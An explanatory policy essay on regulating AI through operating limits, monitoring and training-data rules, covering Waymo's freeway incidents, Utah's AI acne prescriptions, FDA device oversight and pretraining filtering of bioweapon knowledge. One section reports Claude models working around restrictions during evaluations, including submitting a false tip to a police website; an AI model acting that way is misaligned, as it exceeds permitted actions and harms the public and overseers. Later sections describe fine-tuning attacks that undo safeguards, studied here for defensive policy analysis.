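Each car must record its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the recording for three years. Investigators therefore get the deployment inputs, which the EU AI Act does not generally require systems to log. But the rule covers only collisions, so it may leave no record of a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

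### Waymo's freeway restriction

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo described these events in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

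Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May. On 16 June, it began installing new software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

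On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson says the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

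Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week across all its markets. The company also continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It then paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

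On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first is for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no permanent remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The second is for a fault at intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view. Waymo had completed the software update for that fault on 6 November.

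The DMV had harsher options. Its rules let it suspend vehicles whose driving software is under an open recall, and the recall for closed lanes appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Waymo's rival Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. The freeway restriction kept Waymo's cars out of the conditions that worried the DMV and left most of the service running.

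### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has defended its safety record by reporting 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers over the same distance. The figure comes from the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Waymo, which sells the rides, made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human driving it treats as comparable. The human crash rate has to match the roads where Waymo drives and account for minor crashes that people never report. An independent team might well get a different percentage, but Waymo would have to have overstated the human rate more than fivefold for the gap to disappear.

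The figure is much less useful for judging the risk at closed lanes, where a fleet with a very good average record can still endanger people repairing a freeway. None of the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents caused an injury, so they would not have changed the figure even if they had fallen within the period it covers. Most of the miles were probably on city streets, because the public could not take freeway rides until November 2025.

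### What a training-data rule could have done, and how fast

A rule like Article 10 of the AI Act would require the training data to reflect where the cars run, including freeway construction zones. Had such a rule applied before November 2025, Waymo might have collected more examples of cones, ramp signs and partly closed roads. But *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes millions of miles of tests on public, closed and simulated roads, along with synthetic scenarios that varied the behaviour of the car, other people's actions and the surroundings. Waymo already had a great deal of data, so an inspector would have had to find a gap that its own engineers had missed.

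More training examples would probably help most where the car fails to recognise a construction zone, and less where it recognises a hazard but responds badly. On 20 April 2026, for example, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A developer could train a car to stop in that situation, but a rule requiring representative data does not specify what the car should do.

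Operating limits took effect much faster than software fixes in all three cases:

| Problem in 2026 | Time until an operating limit | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | Same day | Still in development on 6 May |
| Freeway construction, 18 May | 1 day | Started after 29 days and reached every car after 42; similar incidents occurred in the autumn |
| Closure near Burlingame, 5 November | 6 days, by order of the DMV | None by 30 November |

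A training-data rule could not have changed the cars' behavior this quickly once they were in use, because Waymo would have had to gather examples, retrain the software and test it first. Waymo could impose limits quickly partly because it owns the cars and controls their maps and software. A company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals might have to persuade each one to stop using it on a certain ward.

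The freeway restriction keeps Waymo's driverless cars away from freeway lane closures, but the software still needs better data or better code to get better at recognising them. Waymo can collect examples of closures by continuing freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Rules can also limit what a system may output. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit reduces the harm from a mistake, *h*ᵢ in the sum above. The system might choose an unsuitable cream, but it cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

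Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A first prescription gives the AI more responsibility than a renewal, which continues a medication the patient already takes. For the acne system's first 100 patients, a physician therefore approves every prescription. A physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400 patients, and then checks a weekly sample.

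If the system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred cases without a serious error would therefore make an error rate above 3 per cent unlikely, and 500 would make a rate above 0.6 per cent unlikely. Even at 0.6 per cent, the system could make 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients, so the weekly sample is still useful, especially if later patients differ from the first 500.

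### Anthropic's evaluations on the live internet

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. According to the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

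Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a stronger limit than an instruction to avoid certain websites because it does not depend on the model following instructions. Without a connection, for example, a model cannot send the police a tip.

The suspension removes one source of harm during Anthropic's testing, but it may also make the evaluations less realistic by making the test inputs less like those the models receive in use. Many customers' agents work on the live web, where a model might behave differently than on stored or simulated pages.

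### Costs of limits and ways to reduce them

Operating limits deny people the benefits of using the system outside those limits. Without freeway service, some Waymo riders in Los Angeles may have longer trips, and others may choose a human-driven car. If Waymo's 82 per cent figure also held on freeways, riders who switched to human-driven cars would face a higher risk of injury, even though the restriction made road workers safer. A regulator should count both effects, but it can see incidents at closures much more easily than the crashes that driverless cars might have avoided.

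A system may also fail to detect that conditions have changed. A car that misses the cones around a closed lane gets no signal to stop. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these cases. An operator can also base the limit on something easier to detect. After the flood incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The cars no longer had to assess the water correctly, but they also lost access to some dry roads.

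Information from outside the car can also help. The closures in Phoenix were planned, so an accurate list of roadworks could have warned the cars before their cameras detected a sign. But such a list is also a deployment input, and it can be wrong or out of date. An emergency boundary can likewise become inaccurate when the hazard moves, as it did when the highway patrol was slowing traffic on Highway 280.

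General-purpose models are harder to limit in this way. A taxi company can list the roads it serves, but the developer of a chatbot cannot list every task people will give it. A list short enough to test thoroughly would exclude much of what makes the model useful. A business that deploys the model can set narrower limits, as when a bank offers an assistant only for questions about lost cards. Developers can also restrict an agent's tools and permissions, which works even for tasks nobody foresaw. Neither measure does much about harmful text answers from a general chatbot.

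The main way to reduce the benefits lost to operating limits is to start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. For example, CBS News reported that on 21 November 2025 the California DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Before that, Waymo had mainly been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles.

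The evidence has to be strong enough for the scale of use. If a company drives the required 50,000 miles without entering a closed lane, its cars could still enter one about every 17,000 miles, by the same arithmetic as in the Utah example. At half a million trips a week averaging five miles each, that would be about 150 incidents a week. Waymo had driven far more than the minimum before it opened freeway rides to the public, and still had incidents.

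A company also needs to check that a fix works before it widens the limits again. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo restored freeway rides in stages after the May pause, starting in Phoenix. By the autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

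## How medical device regulators combine the two

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews evidence about the data behind an AI device, limits the uses for which a company may sell it, and collects reports of harm after its release. It also lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass, whereas Waymo needs the California DMV's approval each time it adds a new type of road. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*.

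### From intended use to clearance

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its manufacturer first states the intended use, which might be frontal X-rays of adults taken on fixed digital machines. This statement limits the deployment inputs and determines which patients and machines the test data must cover. However, the FDA does not regulate how doctors practise medicine, so a doctor who runs the program on an infant's X-ray usually breaks no device law. The software can enforce part of the limit, for example by rejecting any file that gives the patient's age as under 18.

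The manufacturer would probably then apply through the 510(k) procedure, in which it shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Over 96 per cent of AI devices take this route, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025). In its application, the manufacturer would report how many collapsed lungs the program finds and how often it raises a false alarm, ideally for each type of machine and group of patients.

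The FDA's most detailed advice on this evidence is in its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The draft recommends that manufacturers keep test data independent of training data, explain how well both represent the intended patients, describe the inputs the device accepts, and plan how to monitor the device. It was still a draft in October 2026. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, one group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after release but does not require it.

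Acts of Congress and FDA regulations are binding, and they require manufacturers to obtain authorisation, run a quality system and report serious harm. Final guidance only gives the FDA's current view of how to comply, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law. Draft guidance has even less force. A manufacturer that ignores either kind of guidance breaks no rule by doing so, but it may face more questions during review.

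Clearance is also weak evidence of how a device will perform later. Manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past records, and the FDA has acknowledged that such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions, as Medical Device Network reports.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer ordinarily needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change, so manufacturers generally keep the parameters locked, even as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

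A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer make planned changes to a device without another application, provided the FDA authorises the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, and Congress later wrote its power to authorise them into law, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In its final guidance, FDA (2024) describes a plan as often the least burdensome way to improve a device in steps. The current version of the guidance dates from August 2025.

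Suppose the maker of the X-ray program expects hospitals to use more portable machines, which often produce poorer images. Its plan could allow it to retrain the model on 5,000 portable X-rays from at least five hospitals. The new version would have to find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on a separate set of portable X-rays, with the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval also at or above 90 per cent. It would also have to do no worse than the old version on images from fixed machines.

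If the new version finds 190 of 200 collapsed lungs, its sensitivity is 95 per cent, with an interval from about 91 to 97 per cent, so it passes. If it finds 19 of 20, the sensitivity is the same, but the interval starts at about 75 per cent and the version fails. If it passes, the manufacturer adds portable machines to the instructions and releases the update. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old version and use it only with fixed machines. A version that also detected pneumonia would need a new application because the plan did not cover it.

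Here the manufacturer prepares for new deployment inputs by adding training data, and it has to choose the pass mark before it sees the result. Otherwise, it could pick a mark that the new version happened to meet.

A manufacturer can still overestimate its model's performance by reusing the same test data too often. In simulations, FDA researchers repeatedly retrained models and tested each version on the same small data set. The measured AUROC rose substantially above the models' true performance, because changes that happened to suit those test patients looked like real improvements. A plan that allows frequent updates therefore needs fresh test cases from time to time.

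Manufacturers also have to anticipate the change when they write the plan. In 2018, a manufacturer could have promised to retrain its model on recent patients, but it could not have specified how well the model should distinguish bacterial sepsis from COVID-19.

### When inputs decide whether software is a device

Some medical software does not have to go through this process. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. One restricts its inputs by barring it from analysing a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. The other three require it to work with medical information, support a professional's decisions about care, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

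The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. A program that analyses a chest X-ray is a device even if it explains its conclusion clearly. A program that reads the radiologist's written report on the same X-ray and suggests treatments from published guidelines might not be a device, as long as the doctor can check its reasoning.

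This distinction makes sense because a doctor can compare a recommendation with a two-paragraph report but cannot easily check how a model interpreted millions of pixels or a night of heart signals. The distinction is less convincing for large language models. A doctor can read the same notes as the model and still not know why it recommended one drug over another, because its written explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

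The rule also gives companies a reason to choose text inputs over images, because a product that switches to text could avoid FDA review of its training data even though patients might face much the same risk. AHA wants the FDA not to apply monitoring standards to excluded tools, since a hospital may need one for only six months and extra requirements could delay it. That is a fair concern for small, temporary tools, but a widely used one could become less accurate without the FDA knowing.

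### What adverse-event reports miss

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE, which it developed when devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and artificial hips.

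In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works for AI. They linked 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two thirds of the reports concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes from patients' samples (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a smartphone app (275 reports).

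These numbers don't show that either product is unsafe. The database does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The two manufacturers may also report more diligently than others.

The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 32 per cent had no date, compared with 22 per cent of reports on medical devices in general. Without this information, an analyst cannot tell whether errors are concentrated at one hospital or began after a software update. Manufacturers classified 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, but neither account included any reason to blame the device.

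Even complete reports would probably not reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose a sepsis model used to miss 20 of every 100 cases and now misses 30. Each of the ten extra patients looks like one of the 20 the model was always expected to miss, and the software has not malfunctioned in any obvious way. Babic and colleagues note that distribution shift does not fit the categories the FDA uses for malfunctions. Detecting the decline requires dividing the missed cases by all cases, and nobody has to report the total number of cases to the FDA.

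AHA suggests that the reporting form include new fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it now serves. These would help investigators, but a hospital could fill them in only after noticing a problem. Regular accuracy checks on a random sample of patients would be more useful, because they can reveal a decline even when no single case looks unusual.

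### AEGIS and automatic decisions about updates

A change control plan has to specify when a manufacturer should update a model and when it should withdraw one. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS to turn such a plan into rules that software can apply. Whenever new data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model, tests the new version on a fixed group of patients, and measures how far the inputs have moved from a reference set. It then approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It can also raise a separate alarm about the version already in use.

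The researchers tested AEGIS on a sepsis model, using a fixed test group of 4,067 patients. The original model caught 72.3 per cent of sepsis cases. AEGIS was set to reject any version that caught fewer than 65 per cent, and to send a version for review if it fell more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. The researchers then created situations to trigger each decision. A version that caught 70.2 per cent went to clinicians for review, but AEGIS approved the next version, which caught 69.7 per cent. An inspector would probably ask a manufacturer with rules like these to explain why the two versions were treated differently.

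For the final version, the researchers added a batch of 25,000 corrupted records to the training data. This version caught only 42.8 per cent of sepsis cases, so AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the version in use. Its AUROC was still 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the original model. A plan that tested only the AUROC might have accepted it.

Another test checked whether AEGIS could tell apart batches of real patients from two hospitals. It detected every batch of 500 or more from the second hospital. At each batch size, it raised no false alarms on 100 batches from the first hospital, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The batches were random samples from existing records, so they did not reproduce the seasonal changes and new laboratory equipment that could set off alarms in daily use.

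Afdideh and colleagues describe AEGIS as a proof of concept with illustrative thresholds. It detects covariate shift but not concept shift. Setting the thresholds also requires medical judgement that software cannot supply. In the sepsis trial, sensitivity differed by as much as 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes, which was within the researchers' fairness limit. Doctors and patients might well want a stricter limit.

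### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative devices are harder to test because patients and doctors can type almost anything into them. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

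The FDA suggests judging each function on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through directing someone to do something, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on both scales. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries much more risk, although it is also only information. Software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke carries more risk than software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection.

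A company could not lower its product's rating just by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling a patient to change an insulin dose. Sending every patient to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

The FDA proposes to test these devices somewhat as medical boards test doctors, using only some of the cases they might meet. A manufacturer would first run the finished product through large sets of test cases on skills such as clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies, calculating doses and resisting prompt injection. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this confirmation could range from a test on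 data from past patients to a prospective clinical study, depending on the device and its risks.

This approach puts less weight on training data, partly because the manufacturer may know very little about it. Many companies will build devices on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another developer. The Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, notes that such companies often have limited access to information about the model's training methods and data sets. The FDA would therefore evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model alone.

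But the training data can still affect whether a test is valid. If the foundation model was trained on web pages that include the test questions and answers, it may score well because it memorized them. A manufacturer that does not know what was in the training data cannot rule this out, so it needs private test cases that have never been online.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a foundation model's developer would confidentially describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and how the developer will announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A developer with many customers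 outside medicine may not want the extra work.

Updates are another difficulty, since a device can change when the foundation model's developer releases a new version. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, has proposed testing the device every night to catch this. Suppose a device normally answers 95 per cent of 500 test questions correctly. A fall to 90 per cent would mean 25 more wrong answers, far more than chance would usually produce. However, a fixed set of questions can only reveal changes in the model, so the nightly score will stay the same if the hospital's patients change.

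The FDA asks whether agents need extra checks but does not propose separate rules for them. Its suggested tests include seeing whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

### Whether monitoring can make up for less testing

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the paper on whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, which may be the most important question for manufacturers. To monitor a device, manufacturers could repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

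The consultancy Innolitics strongly supports the idea. A study before release covers one version of a model and one group of patients, and can cost more than a young company can afford. Monitoring continues as the model and patients change, and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest here, but the argument fits the case of Epic's sepsis model, whose accuracy varied greatly between health systems.

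Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 uses. A study of 500 cases has a 61 per cent chance of including no such error. If doctors then use the device 100,000 times in the first month, it will make about 100 dangerous errors. Clinicians who review a random 1 per cent of those outputs, or 1,000 cases, will see one dangerous error on average and have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

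That might be acceptable for a device that suggests creams for a rash, but not for one that starts stroke treatment. The FDA could allow the trade only where a wrong output would do limited harm, or require a gradual start, as Utah did with acne prescriptions. The FDA would also need much better information than MAUDE now provides.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. Under earlier guidance, evidence gathered after a device's release could settle some remaining questions about it, but in the experience of Lenz's firm, the agency has been reluctant to accept such evidence. Lenz also points out that current quality rules require manufacturers to retest a device when they change its design, but a generative device may get worse without any distinct change. The monitoring proposals may therefore need new legal authority.

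The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants clear criteria for placing a product on them. It fears that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to a much heavier burden, and that companies would design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. It also objects to the word "competency" because it could suggest that a system has human-like general ability. The Chamber would prefer tests of the specific tasks a company sells the device for.

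The Chamber's request for criteria is reasonable, and Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Testing only specific tasks is less convincing for a chatbot that accepts any question. A manufacturer could avoid part of this problem by narrowing what the language model does. For example, in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product in which, according to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions.

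The Chamber also argues that the FDA should not presume that a function is riskier just because patients use it. Whether patient use adds risk depends on the function. A doctor can correct a chatbot's summary that a patient brings to an appointment, but a patient who changes a dose at home has no doctor there to catch a mistake.

### European device law and ChestLink

In the European Union, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion based on inputs, so software that reads a radiologist's report can be a device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or treatment.

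The European definition of an incident is also broader, because it includes deterioration in a device's performance. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could substantially change the balance of benefits and risks. In principle, this would cover a sepsis model that starts missing 30 per cent of cases instead of 20, but the manufacturer would first have to learn about the missed cases from hospitals.

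EU law is less clear about planned updates. The AI Act lets a provider avoid a new assessment for future changes by describing them in its original documentation. But Afdideh and colleagues note that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's change control plan, and that it is still unclear which changes count as substantial.

Radiologists have asked for measures on both training data and deployment inputs. The European Society of Radiology's 2025 recommendations on the AI Act cover the quality of data sets, training for radiologists, human oversight and monitoring in use. A year earlier, the society and its counterparts in North America, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement that suggested ways to monitor AI tools after installation and to judge whether any could work without a radiologist. Neither document is binding, but a radiology department can write such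 conditions into a purchase contract.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is an early example of software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It received European certification in 2022 to do this only for images it classifies as normal with high confidence, and it sends all others to a radiologist. The manufacturer therefore limits the system's autonomy according to its output.

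In a 2023 study, the Danish researchers Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. Specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink correctly classed 120 of the 429 as normal, so it could have cut the radiologists' X-ray workload by about 8 per cent. It also classed ten abnormal X-rays as normal, including one with a critical finding.

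ChestLink caught 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, but 10 of the 130 reports it would have issued alone were wrong, or about 8 per cent. In a clinic where 20 per cent of X-rays were abnormal, if ChestLink performed as well on normal and abnormal X-rays as it did before, less than 1 per cent of its solo reports would be wrong, and it could handle about 22 per cent of the workload. The same software is therefore more useful and more reliable in a screening clinic than in a hospital with many seriously ill patients.

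Limited autonomy also makes the software's mistakes harder to monitor. When a radiologist reads every image, the hospital can compare the radiologist's conclusion with the software's. But nobody routinely reads the X-rays that ChestLink reports as normal, which are the only ones where its mistakes could go straight to a patient's record. To check for these mistakes, a hospital would need radiologists to read a random sample of those X-rays, which would use up some of the time the software saved.

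### Who does the monitoring

Hospitals and doctors want manufacturers to be responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers told the FDA that the makers of generative devices are best equipped to evaluate them. In its 2025 letter, the AHA said that hospitals often cannot see how a model works, and that rural hospitals may have no staff to monitor one. For this reason, many rural hospitals have not adopted AI tools, and a costly monitoring duty could widen the gap between them and larger hospitals.

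Manufacturers mostly oppose new duties as well. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the measuring, and device companies asked the agency to rely on its existing rules. Industry groups argued that the current quality-system regulation was enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules give manufacturers a way to investigate complaints, but evidence from MAUDE suggests that gradual failures seldom produce useful ones.

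If a hospital reviews 400 patient records a year for each model, at 15 minutes each, one model requires 100 hours of skilled work a year. Twenty models would require about one full-time employee. Manufacturers could pay for these reviews, though they might recover the money by raising prices.

Manufacturers cannot do everything themselves, however, because hospitals have the diagnoses and know when they have changed a laboratory test. In a sensible division, the manufacturer would supply the monitoring software, set the limits and pay for the reviews, while the hospital would provide the records and report changes to its equipment. A rural hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would still have too few to measure a model's accuracy well. The manufacturer could combine results from 50 such hospitals, which would reveal a fault common to all of them but might hide a serious one at a single hospital.

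## Dangerous knowledge: removing it from training data or screening requests

Better training data usually makes a medical device safer, but a general-purpose model can become more dangerous if its training data includes accurate research useful for biological or chemical weapons. Developers can remove this material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. They can also leave it in and screen users' requests and the model's replies.

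Researchers can't safely publish tests built on real weapons instructions, so they often substitute WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Neither a high nor a low score proves whether a model could help make a weapon.

### How developers filter pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a filter for dangerous biology. The first pass has to use little compute because the training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and ordinary software searched the training set for those terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without further checks.

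A classifier, in this case a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then estimate how likely each remaining document is to be hazardous. This step is useful because a word like "pathogen" also appears in hospital leaflets. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and replaces the lost volume with other text.

The developer then trains a model from scratch on what remains. The two filtering steps use less than 1 per cent of the computing power that training needs, but a developer who wants to filter an existing model's data has to repeat the whole training run. Finally, the developer compares the new model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. The comparison should cover dangerous topics, general knowledge, and harmless subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as school biology, where an imprecise filter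 would do the most damage.

In the main stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues filtered with only the word list, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents. In a shorter final stage, adding the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) puts the filter's recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, at 98 per cent and its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, at 44 per cent. Precision on the full training set was probably even lower, because 44 per cent would mean that nearly 4 per cent of ordinary web documents are about dangerous biology. A filter that looks for a topic may also miss planted examples, which can look harmless.

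### What a filtered model can still do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On a stricter version in which the model rated each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

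The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of sensitive biology, whereas safeguards that developers add after training have typically failed within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not undo the effects of filtering.

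*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps would cost only about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get, since making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000. That cost would deter a lone attacker more than a state, and it would no longer deter anyone once somebody shared a suitable data set.

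The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included in the input. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

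Filtering training data seems better at removing facts than at preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model can produce an insult without any rare knowledge.

### Later filtering experiments

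Anthropic ran its own experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the filtered model's accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

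(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

Filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model did barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a filter would remove from a far more capable model.

Chen and colleagues also had trouble choosing a classifier. On test documents written by a language model, the most accurate classifier was a large model prompted with a set of rules. When they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suggest that real documents differed from the artificial ones, which would make this another case of distribution shift.

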